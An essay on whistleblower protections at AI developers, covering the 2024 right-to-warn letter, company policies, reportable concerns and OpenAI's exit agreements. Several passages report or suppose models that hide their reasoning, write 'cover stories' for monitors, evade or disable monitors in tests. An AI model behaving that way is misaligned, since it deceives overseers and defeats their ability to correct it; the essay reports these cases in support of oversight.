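The letter differs most clearly from the standards on anonymity. The Council of Europe's drafters hoped that good legal protection would make anonymity unnecessary, and in their commentary on Principle 12 they wrote of discouraging "anonymous denunciations". They also warned that anonymous whistleblowers may later be identified and can then look as if they acted in bad faith. The signatories had no such legal protection, and nearly half of them withheld their names even from a letter that revealed no secrets. It is reasonable for people in that position to want anonymity, despite its drawbacks for investigators.

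Anonymity will often be hard to provide. If only five people at a company know about an unpublished test result, a report about it narrows the search to those five, however good the software is. The word "verifiably" presumably means that staff should be able to check for themselves that the company cannot trace them. The G20's version would help investigators, because people could hide their identity but still exchange messages with whoever receives the report.

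The letter's complaint that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity describes American law much better than it describes the Recommendation. Under Principle 2, every state should cover at least violations of law and human rights, and risks to public health and safety and to the environment. A model that escapes its developers' control is a risk to public safety on any ordinary reading. Some of the letter's other dangers, such as misinformation and the entrenchment of inequality, are less clearly covered, and each state would have to decide whether to include them. The Council's commentary also names the United Kingdom, Google DeepMind's home country, as one whose law lists broad categories of risk or wrongdoing, so the complaint was too general even for the companies in question.

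None of the four demands requires a concern to be well founded. Under Principle 22 of the Recommendation, people who turn out to be wrong keep their protection if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was accurate. The signatories probably assumed a similar condition (Hilton wrote of "responsibly disclosing" concerns), but critics noticed that it was not in the letter.

### The objections

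Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form but called the letter a serious error. He argued that confidential information from an AI developer can be dangerous if the wrong people get it, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. In his view, a right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material would have been enough.

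Achiam also worried that product teams would stop trusting safety researchers. Staff at AI companies had long talked about catastrophic risk in public, often with their leaders' support, on the understanding that they kept company secrets. If product teams feared that a safety researcher might later reveal what was said in a meeting, they would stop inviting safety researchers, and the people best placed to notice a danger would know less about it.

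Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. Colleagues had brought Askell into discussions of product launches because they trusted Askell to be reasonable, even though they knew an ethical objection could delay or stop a launch. This is a good counterexample to the idea that colleagues always shut out people who might object. But Askell was describing objections made inside the company, which is little evidence of how colleagues would treat someone who might go to a newspaper afterwards.

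The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate process where one exists, so "carte blanche" overstates what they wanted. The charge is fairer where no such process exists, because the only limit then is that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and the person who discloses it decides what is necessary. Adding the Recommendation's test of reasonable grounds would meet part of the objection without burdening honest whistleblowers much.

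It would not deal with trade secrets and security. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, and cites the technology's implications for national security. The concern is real, because a detailed warning about a weak safeguard also helps attackers find it. Principle 5 of the Recommendation allows states to apply special rules to national security information, although the commentary adds that they may not leave the whistleblower without any protection. The commentary also names intellectual property as an employer's interest to be balanced against the public's, and gives no right to disclose confidential information unrelated to the danger. An engineer can usually warn that a model evades its monitors without explaining how the company trained it.

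Disagreement with management is the hardest of these problems. OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its policy that when a decision was well intentioned, well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." A company needs a rule like this, or staff could treat every lost argument about a launch as grounds for going to the press. But managers who are making a terrible mistake will usually also believe that they debated it properly. The independent organisation in the second demand could help by judging whether the company had really considered a concern, though the signatories did not give it that task.

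Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories and thought the first three demands should be uncontroversial, but he rejected the fourth. He argued that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate against someone who had published its secrets, and that the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He thought that in a real emergency people should break the rules and accept the consequences, although companies should not sue or blacklist them for it. This approach relies on a very small number of people. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, and hardly anyone is known to have refused.

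Others complained about missing evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that sceptics would see another dire warning with nothing compelling behind it. This is an odd criticism of people who were asking for permission to share evidence. Still, the letter contained no specific allegation, and Nanda explicitly denied wanting to warn about anything at either employer, past or present. The letter was a proposal about how disclosures should work, and was barely a disclosure itself under the Recommendation's definitions.

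### What the companies did

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April 2024 and a new board safety committee. Ziegler answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its commitments. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Verma and Tiku for *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. None of the three companies took up the four demands as a set.

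Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University, told TechRepublic that big technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them. Her prediction was roughly right about the fourth demand but too pessimistic about the others.

OpenAI had begun to drop its non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. The policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in October (OpenAI, 2024) covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy, which was the limitation the signatories had complained about. The revision of January 2026 removed that limitation, and OpenAI now accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Staff may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first.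 AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

OpenAI's policy still falls well short of the four demands. OpenAI promises that it cannot trace people who use the anonymous line, but its own compliance team runs the line, which does not connect to regulators or an independent organisation. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. It protects going public only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires such protection in limited circumstances. Elsewhere, an employee who went public as the fourth demand describes would have to rely on a statute for protection, if one applied.

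In June 2024, Anthropic stopped using non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. In November 2025 it still had no public whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded three internal channels for safety concerns and a plan to share more. Anthropic published part of a policy a month later. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), this part explains how to report suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Concerns about dangers the framework does not cover would have to go through one of the other channels.

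Google DeepMind seems to have made the fewest public changes. According to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy in January 2026. The same case study gives the Future of Life Institute's scores for whether companies let non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements block safety warnings. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. A low score means that a company has not disclosed any protection, though it may have some that outsiders cannot see.

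The Information reports that while OpenAI, Anthropic and others were improving their own policies, they lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group asked AI companies to publish their policies. It is hard to say how much of what the companies did was a response to the letter's thirteen signatories, since the scandal over exit agreements, the complaint to the securities regulator, letters from senators and new state laws also pushed them to improve their policies.

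The signatories have mostly done well. Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, so signing the letter did not keep them out of the industry. But this is weak evidence about what happens to people who disclose secrets, because no signatory disclosed any in the letter.

### Later letters from AI staff

In April 2025 more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned restructuring. They warned that it would remove safeguards in the company's governance (Goldman, 2025). The appeal was public and addressed to authorities with the power to act.

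Achiam, who had called the 2024 letter a mistake, argued that year that staff were free to criticise as long as they kept confidences. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, a small nonprofit accused the company of intimidating its critics. Achiam commented publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune (2025). He revealed no secrets but still saw a possible risk, which suggests that the freedom he had described was less secure than it had looked.

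A thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter published in July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They urged the American government to slow AI development so that safety and security could catch up (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The 2024 letter had only five signatories who still worked at the companies concerned, and four of them were anonymous. Signing alongside many others offers some protection, and a petition about policy does not require anyone to reveal confidential information.

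Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, acted alone. The speaker of New York's city council later invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October and urged other AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

In the same month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's safety committee and two advisory bodies, and then published the letter. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* mentions neither the right to warn nor any whistleblowing standard. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to protect open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. The last request is close to the third demand in the 2024 letter.

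Their accounts of the dismissals differ from each other and from OpenAI's. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and then failed to remove when asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on shared commitments to keep models monitorable, and reported checking with superiors and removing sensitive details before sharing documents. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR.

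Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI had still been working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI replied the day after they published the letter that its policies had been clear (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The January 2026 policy would not have helped the researchers much. It explains at length which public authorities staff may approach, but outside the European appendix its only guidance on private organisations like METR is the ban on unauthorised disclosure to third parties, and it does not specify who can authorise disclosure.

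## Deciding what may be reported: broken laws, broken promises and lawful risks

The second decision is what people may report. All of the standards cover bribing a foreign official, so that case is easy. The decision is harder when a company has broken only its own promises, or when it has broken no law or promise but is still putting the public at risk.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. An AI developer promises in its published safety framework to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results. It then releases a model along with a safety report. A contractor who runs such tests for the company compares the report with the test logs and finds that the published dangerous-capability results came from an earlier version of the model. The company then trained the model for several more weeks,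 and as far as the contractor can tell, nobody repeated the tests. The framework required the tests, but no law where the company operates did.

The contractor does not know whether the extra training made the released model more dangerous than the one the company tested, or whether anyone meant to mislead. Somebody may have honestly decided that the old results still applied.

### The options from narrow to wide

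Drafters have roughly four options, and the contractor's position depends heavily on which one they choose.

| What people may report | Where the option appears | Could the contractor report? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption offences | Article 33 of the UN convention; the OECD's bribery recommendation | No |
| Any breach of the law | Principle 2 of the Recommendation; paragraph A.9 of the OECD Guidelines; ISO 37002 | Only by finding a law that the company broke |
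| Breaches of the company's own policies | Paragraph A.9; ISO 37002; the G20's 2015 principle for business | Yes, because the framework required the test |
| Risks to the public, lawful or not | Principle 2; paragraph A.10 of the OECD Guidelines; ISO 37002 | Probably, if releasing an untested model counts as a risk to public safety |

If a policy covered only breaches of the law, the contractor would have to identify an offence to report. Publishing misleading test results might break a rule against deceiving customers or investors, but a model tester is poorly placed to judge whether it does, and the company's lawyers would presumably argue that it does not.

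The Recommendation goes further by including risks to public safety in the minimum set by Principle 2, but it leaves out the third option. The Council of Europe deliberately defined "public interest" only as the general welfare or well-being of the public. It expected countries to disagree about borderline cases, and the European Court of Human Rights also leaves that judgement largely to national authorities. Norway, for example, defines the public interest in simple terms, while Romania lists broad categories.

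The Council's commentary has its own list of what whistleblower rules typically cover, including crime, breaches of law and regulations, abuse of authority, and risks to public health, safety and the environment. The list includes gross mismanagement only at public bodies and charitable foundations, and it omits a company's breach of its own policy. The contractor would therefore have to present the missing test as a risk to public safety. This is a decent argument, since hazard tests are meant to find such risks and nobody knows what the missing one would have found. A sceptical judge could reply that a missing test is not in itself a danger. The list ends with "a cover-up of any of the above", which would help if someone had used the old results to hide a known hazard, but the contractor has no evidence of that.

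The G20 Principles are hard to place in the table. Under Principle 2, G20 countries "should endeavour to adopt a broad but clear definition of wrongdoing", but the principle does not supply one. Because the G20 was mainly concerned with corruption, a government that protected only reports of crime could probably claim to have followed the principle. Principle 2 also covers information "tending to show the deliberate concealment" of wrongdoing. A drafter should copy this addition, because it is sometimes easier to show that a company hid a test result than to show what the result meant. However, the addition only protects people who report the concealment of something that already counts as wrongdoing.

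ISO 37002 has the widest definition of wrongdoing, which it describes as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". Its examples include breaches of the organisation's policies and anything that creates a risk of harm to public health and safety or the public interest. The harm may be in the future, and may come from one event or a series. The contractor could therefore report the missing test as a broken policy, a risk to the public, or both. The drawback is that ISO's examples also include bullying, conflicts of interest and wasted money, so a company that adopted the definition unchanged would be inviting staff to report these through the same channel as a dangerous model.

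### Why the company's own promises count

Paragraph A.9 of the OECD Guidelines covers reports on practices that contravene "the law, the Guidelines or the enterprise's policies". For an AI developer, the reference to the enterprise's policies matters most, because much of what AI companies have committed to do about dangerous models is in frameworks they wrote themselves.

A framework that a company's leaders have approved and published easily fits ISO's definition of a policy, which is the "intentions and direction of an organization" as formally expressed by its top management. A developer might object that its framework describes intentions and is not a policy, but ISO's definition includes intentions. That definition does not bind anyone who interprets the Guidelines, but it is a fair guide to what businesses mean by the word. The question does not arise for Microsoft, because its promise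 to staff names the framework and, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records, extends to "AI governance at Microsoft more broadly".

Allowing people to report broken promises makes a report much easier to write and check. The contractor only needs to compare the framework with the safety report and the test logs and show that the version numbers differ, without establishing how dangerous the released model is. Managers can confirm this in an afternoon, even if they think the model is harmless.

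The contractor might also be able to rely on the words "the Guidelines" in A.9. In the Guidelines' disclosure chapter, governments ask companies to publish accurate and complete information on all material matters, including foreseeable risks, and to avoid publishing anything insufficient or unclear. A safety report with results from the wrong version arguably falls short of that. This argument is weaker than the one about the framework, because the chapter defines "material" mainly by what would matter to an investor.

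A broken promise can be hard to prove when the promise is vague. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also operate on their own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also had no definitive way to measure that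 kind of autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If an OpenAI employee had relied on the framework to report the missing safeguards that week, the company could have pointed to an explanation it had just published and answered that it had broken no promise. A policy that covers broken promises should therefore protect anyone who relied on a reasonable reading of the promise, even if the company later says it meant something else.

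Outsiders have an even harder time. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally "looks awfully like" one that met the framework's highest danger threshold for cybersecurity. As he read the framework, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before it could continue development. He could only ask whether the company disagreed. Someone on the team that tested the model would have known the results, which is a good reason to let staff report such things.

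The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies failing to keep safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so it is more likely to notice broken commitments than kept ones. But if its account is roughly right, broken promises may be among the most common problems that AI staff could report.

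California has turned some of these promises into law. Under the state's AI safety law, SB 53, large developers must write, implement and comply with a framework (Mayer Brown, 2025). Nolan adds that they may not make misleading statements about their compliance. If the invented company were a large developer subject to SB 53, it might have broken the law both by skipping the test and by publishing the old results as if they were current. The act covers reports that a developer has violated it, as well as warnings of danger from a catastrophic risk (California Legislature). If it protects contractors at all, the contractor would not have to argue about how dangerous the model was. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

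Companies still write the promises, though. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. If a whistleblowing policy covers only broken laws and promises, staff at a company that makes few promises would have little to report, so the least careful developers could end up with the narrowest rules.

### Risks that break no law and no promise

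In November 2026, employees told Mills that their companies' strongest internal models might be too dangerous to release. Mills's sources said that the most advanced of these models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The employees were describing a lawful risk, because nothing they reported is obviously illegal.

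A risky decision may not break a promise either. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A promise to test every model before release does not apply to a model that the company never releases, even though such a model can do a lot of damage. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A reporting policy that covered only products would also miss these models.

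Under the Recommendation and ISO 37002, an employee could report such a risk without identifying a rule the company had broken. Paragraph A.10 of the Guidelines also covers the risk, because it applies to "potential adverse impacts" of a company's operations as well as its products, and operations would include a model the company uses only internally.

The article also shows why companies are nervous about such a wide scope. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. A manager who received a report about these models could fairly answer that the leadership knew about the danger and was working on it.

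That answer works better for some reports than for others. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This may be true, but an investigator could do little with it. Suppose one of them had instead reported that a model gave its monitors a false account of its reasoning in last week's test, and that a team planned to connect the model to the company's main servers on Monday. An investigator could check both claims and perhaps stop the team in time. A company can make such specific reports more likely by putting good examples in its policy, though it cannot force worried people to be this specific.

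### What a person has to believe

People who report lawful risks will sometimes be wrong. Principle 22 of the Recommendation still protects them if they had reasonable grounds. Its drafters also worded it so that protection would not depend on motive or good faith. The contractor would have the same protection even if they wanted revenge on the company for not renewing their contract. This seems right, because the public's interest in learning that nobody tested the model does not depend on why the contractor reported it.

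Other texts do mention good faith. Article 33 requires it, A.9 refers to "bona fide" reports, and the European Court considers it when somebody has gone public. A company that wants to keep the phrase should use the definition in the Council's commentary, where "bona fide" means "without fraud or deceit". Under that definition, a person can be wrong or have an ulterior motive and still act in good faith. Without it, a manager may investigate the contractor's grudge first and never check the test logs.

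ISO adds that a reasonable belief must be based on what the individual has observed, experienced or learned, and that another person in the same circumstances would have to share it. The contractor easily meets this test. If another team had in fact tested the final version and forgotten to update the report, the contractor would have been mistaken, but anyone else looking at the same logs would have made the same mistake.

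The Council's text is less clear about people who are honest but careless. Principle 22 asks for reasonable grounds, but a footnote in the commentary says that only someone who reports information they know to be untrue should lose the law's protection. A company could settle this by requiring only an honest belief for internal reports and reasonable grounds for external ones, because an unfounded accusation does more damage outside the company. The Council wants protection for internal reports to be "as close to automatic as possible", since the employer can look into the problem before any serious harm occurs.

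Under Principle 10, people harmed by a false report keep their ordinary legal rights. If the contractor wrongly accused a named colleague of swapping the test results, the colleague might be able to sue for defamation. The principle covers only natural persons, so the company cannot invoke it on its own behalf.

The commentary is again inconsistent. Principle 10 refers to "inaccurate or misleading information", which could include an honest mistake, but the passage on Principle 22 describes Principle 10 as a protection against people who knowingly report something false. The G20's Principle 9 is clearer, because it allows countries to consider sanctions for reports "proven to be knowingly false". Companies should use the G20's test in their disciplinary rules. The contractor would be wise to report that the version numbers differ and let an investigator find out why.

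### When the experts disagree

Reasonable grounds are harder to judge when the report is a forecast. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* discusses an American rule for government contractors under which a whistleblower may have to show a "substantial and specific danger". Such a danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree about how likely AI disasters are and how soon they might happen. The paper mentions a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that their disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

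The proposal would help people who cannot say how large a danger is, but the test might exclude very little, because almost any warning could slightly reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Unlike a chemist reporting a leak, someone relying on the test would also have to predict what their disclosure will achieve, which depends on what regulators, journalists and the company do next.

Judging the facts and the forecast separately would probably work better. The facts are what the person saw at work, such as a test result, a missing safeguard or an instruction to stop an experiment. For these, the person should need reasonable grounds in the ordinary sense. For the forecast, it should be enough that a competent person with the same information could reach the same conclusion, even if many others would not. Disagreement among experts would then help the person who reports. If a fair number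 of qualified people inside a company think a model is too dangerous to release, their belief is difficult to call unreasonable, even if the company's leaders turn out to be right.

If the policy requires information from the person's work, an employee who believes that companies should stop training new models altogether would probably not be entitled to report every training run. Without that requirement, a critic could object that some serious researcher holds almost any view about AI, including this one. Anyone can hold the opinion that "Advanced AI could kill us all" without working at an AI company. A report that "The new model disabled its monitor in two of our tests, and the safety report leaves this out" contains information, and it is worth protecting whatever the employee thinks about AI in general.

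### A general clause or a list

Some drafters prefer a list of reportable subjects to a general phrase like "risk to the public". The best argument for a list is that it makes clear what people may report. The Council wants states to specify the scope clearly so that people can make "an informed decision" before they report. An engineer told they may report "harm to the public interest" cannot be sure that a weak test environment qualifies, and could find out only after losing their job.

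But a list of AI dangers soon goes out of date. A developer that drew one up in 2023 might have included biological weapons and cyberattacks but left out models that write misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Staff who noticed something new would have to guess whether it was close enough to an item on the list, and the cautious ones would keep quiet. A general clause followed by examples avoids most of this, because the examples give staff something definite to compare their situation with and the general clause covers dangers the company did not foresee.

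Companies may also reasonably worry that ISO's definition will bring in too many reports, since almost any action can cause some harm. A drafter can reduce the problem by sending complaints about bullying and expenses to another channel and by requiring that a risk be serious. Beyond that, it is better to sort reports after they arrive than to discourage people from sending them, because a trivial report takes only a few minutes to read, and discouraging reports could stop someone from reporting the biological weapons test.

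Policy disputes are more difficult. An employee who lost an argument about a launch date may call it a safety concern, and may sincerely believe it is one. A manager could also use OpenAI's rule about disagreement to dismiss the contractor, on the grounds that the company had decided the old results were good enough and the contractor disagreed. It is more useful to ask whether the report contains a fact that the decision-makers did not have, or that they kept from the board, an outside evaluator or the public. The contractor's report contains such a fact, but a complaint that the company should have waited another month usually would not.

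Sometimes a company's leaders know all the facts, have told everyone who ought to know, and still accept a risk that their staff find intolerable. Some of the people who spoke to Mills may feel they are in this position. No definition will settle whether they are whistleblowers or dissenters. The company loses little by protecting them when they take the matter to the board, and if it punished them, their colleagues would become less willing to speak up about other problems.

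A company that wanted a wide scope with reasonably clear limits could use wording like this:

> You may report any information from your work that leads you to believe that the company, or someone working for it, has done or is likely to do any of the following: (a) break the law; (b) break a commitment the company has published about the safety, security or testing of its models, including its safety framework; (c) create or ignore a serious risk to human rights, public health, public safety or the environment, even if no law forbids it; or (d) hide any of these things from the board, an evaluator, a regulator or the public. For example, you may report that we published test results for a different version of a model from the one we released, or that a team is using a model internally without the safeguards it needs. You may also report dangers that nobody has thought of yet. You do not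 need proof, and your motives do not matter. Inside the company, an honest belief is enough. To report outside it, you need reasonable grounds, but other experts do not have to agree with you. You may rely on any reasonable reading of our commitments as they stood at the time. We will discipline someone for a false report only if they knew it was false. Disagreeing with a decision is not enough for a report, which should also say what the people who made the decision did not know, or what they knew and did not pass on.

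The word "serious" applies only to risks, because a broken law or promise is a definite event, whereas almost everything an AI developer does carries some risk. The phrase "as they stood at the time" means that a company cannot rewrite its framework after a report arrives and then claim it broke no promise. A legislator could use the same four categories but would have to define "serious" more precisely, because courts would have to apply it.

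## Protecting the people who report: who is covered, silencing contracts and retaliation

Whether the contractor who found the missing test can safely report it depends on whether the rules cover contractors, what the contractor has signed, and who would have to prove what if the company stopped offering them work.

### Who has protection

Principle 3 of the Recommendation covers everyone who works in the public or private sector, whatever their working relationship and whether or not they are paid. Principle 4 adds people who have left and, "possibly", people who have not started yet but learned of a danger while applying for a job or negotiating a contract.

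The Council of Europe's commentary is more hesitant about contractors. It includes temporary and part-time workers, trainees and volunteers without reservation, but says only that states "might also wish" to protect consultants, freelancers and subcontractors. This is hard to reconcile with the words "all individuals" in Principle 3. The ministers adopted the principle, so someone drafting a law should follow it, but a government that wanted to exclude freelancers could quote the commentary, leaving them unprotected. That would be odd, because the original drafters wanted to protect whistleblowers for their economic dependence on whoever gives them work. Someone on a six-month contract usually depends on that person's goodwill more than a permanent engineer does.

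The G20's Principle 3 calls for protecting "the broadest possible range" of people, including at least employees, public officials and workers, whatever their contracts. It does not mention former staff or applicants. Section XXII of the OECD's bribery recommendation covers both, but applicants only from the advanced stages of recruitment. The OECD gives bad references and blacklisting as examples of retaliation they could face. The OECD also asks governments to consider protecting third persons connected to the whistleblower, which could include a partner who works at the same company.

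People outside an AI developer's permanent staff often know a lot about its work. A candidate for a senior safety job may see unpublished test results during the interviews. Former staff may feel freer to speak than current staff, and eight of the thirteen people who signed the right to warn letter had already left.

Data annotators, who label or rate a model's outputs, may see harmful behaviour before anyone else. Many work for a supplier, and the Recommendation does not fully cover them. Principle 21 protects people against retaliation by their employer or anyone acting on the employer's behalf. Suppose an annotator reports that a model gives detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer tells the supplier to take the annotator off the project. The annotator could complain about the supplier under Principle 21, but not about the developer, which is neither the annotator's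 employer nor acting for it.

Paragraph A.10 of the OECD Guidelines fills most of this gap, because it covers people beyond a company's own workers and reprisals by its business partners, including subcontractors, suppliers, clients and joint venture partners. The developer should therefore not punish the annotator or let the supplier do so.

Paragraph A.10 protects "any persons or groups", including outside evaluators that are organisations. The Recommendation protects only individuals, so it does not cover an organisation like METR. Under A.10, a developer should not cut off such an organisation's access to its models as punishment for criticism. The developer could reply that it never owed anyone access, and it would be difficult to show that criticism was its reason for withdrawing it.

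In *On HRDs and the Updated OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2023), the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders welcomed the new paragraph, which the rapporteur had called for, but wished it had named human rights defenders as a group at particular risk. The rapporteur also observed that the Guidelines, like other non-binding guidance, had not had the hoped-for effect on companies.

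A company can avoid most arguments about employment status if its policy covers anyone who learned of the danger through work, paid or unpaid, for the company or for one of its suppliers, evaluators or partners, including people who have left or are applying. They need not all get the same remedy, since the Council of Europe accepts that the form of protection will depend on the working relationship and the harm. For example, a developer cannot reinstate an annotator it never employed, but it can ask the supplier to.

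### Contracts that keep people quiet

Under Principle 11, an employer should not be able to use someone's legal or contractual obligations to stop them from making a public interest report or disclosure, or to punish them for making one. The Council of Europe applies this to employment contracts and settlement agreements, and concludes that "no one can contract out of the right" to report.

An engineer who accepted a large payment for silence should still be free to report, because the people whom the silence puts at risk were not parties to the agreement and received nothing for it. The principle leaves the rest of the contract in force, so a developer can still enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who sells its training methods to a competitor.

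The second part of the G20's Principle 4 does much the same for non-disclosure and severance agreements, but allows countries to specify limited exceptions.

The OECD's bribery text asks governments to "prohibit or render invalid" clauses that reduce whistleblowers' legal protections, but it applies only to reports to the authorities and to clauses "designed or intended" to do so. A company could argue that it designed a ban on criticism to protect its reputation and never thought about whistleblowers. Under Principle 11, the clause's purpose doesn't matter. Anyone who borrows the OECD's wording should therefore replace "designed or intended to" with "that would".

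Prohibiting a clause is better than making it unenforceable, because people tend to obey clauses they believe are valid. Few engineers know which parts of their contract a court would strike out, and few want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Chris Baker, a lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, thinks employers understand this. He told The Washington Post (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, 2024) that companies had learned that leaks can cost far more than lawsuits, so they accept the risk of being sued.

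### The OpenAI exit agreements

Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024 and published leaked documents five days later. People who left the company had to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would have breached it, according to the first Vox report, which Futurism quotes.

Employees normally regard vested shares as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI's termination letter gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week and learned that the company required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

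Most people signed. After one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional sales that a private company arranges for its shareholders. Someone shut out of these sales might own millions of dollars in shares and be unable to sell them for years, even though OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing back.

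The founding documents of the company that held the shares also let OpenAI reduce the vested shares of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who took part in a sale. These clauses could affect whistleblowers who had never signed an exit agreement, because OpenAI could dismiss them and then take their shares.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, though he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published the founding documents, which Altman had signed in April 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

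The signature does not prove what Altman knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused him in a court declaration of lying to employees about it. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. For a drafter, it matters more that the clause remained in place for five years. Either nobody responsible for the exit papers read them with whistleblowers in mind, or somebody did and left them unchanged. A company should assign a named person to check these papers every year.

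OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. It told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing most of them. OpenAI was vaguer about share sales, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change. Vox noted that the company had still not promised to let everyone sell.

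In June, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, and their lawyers followed it with a letter on 1 July. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up any reward for whistleblowing and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They also complained that the ban on criticism had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, published by the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, adds a complaint about the duty to keep the agreements confidential.

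OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), the company said this right included raising issues with national, federal and state authorities. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

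On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the new contracts. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. If nobody had asked, the answer might have been hard to interpret, because employees could have been ignoring the permission rule or could have been too afraid to ask.

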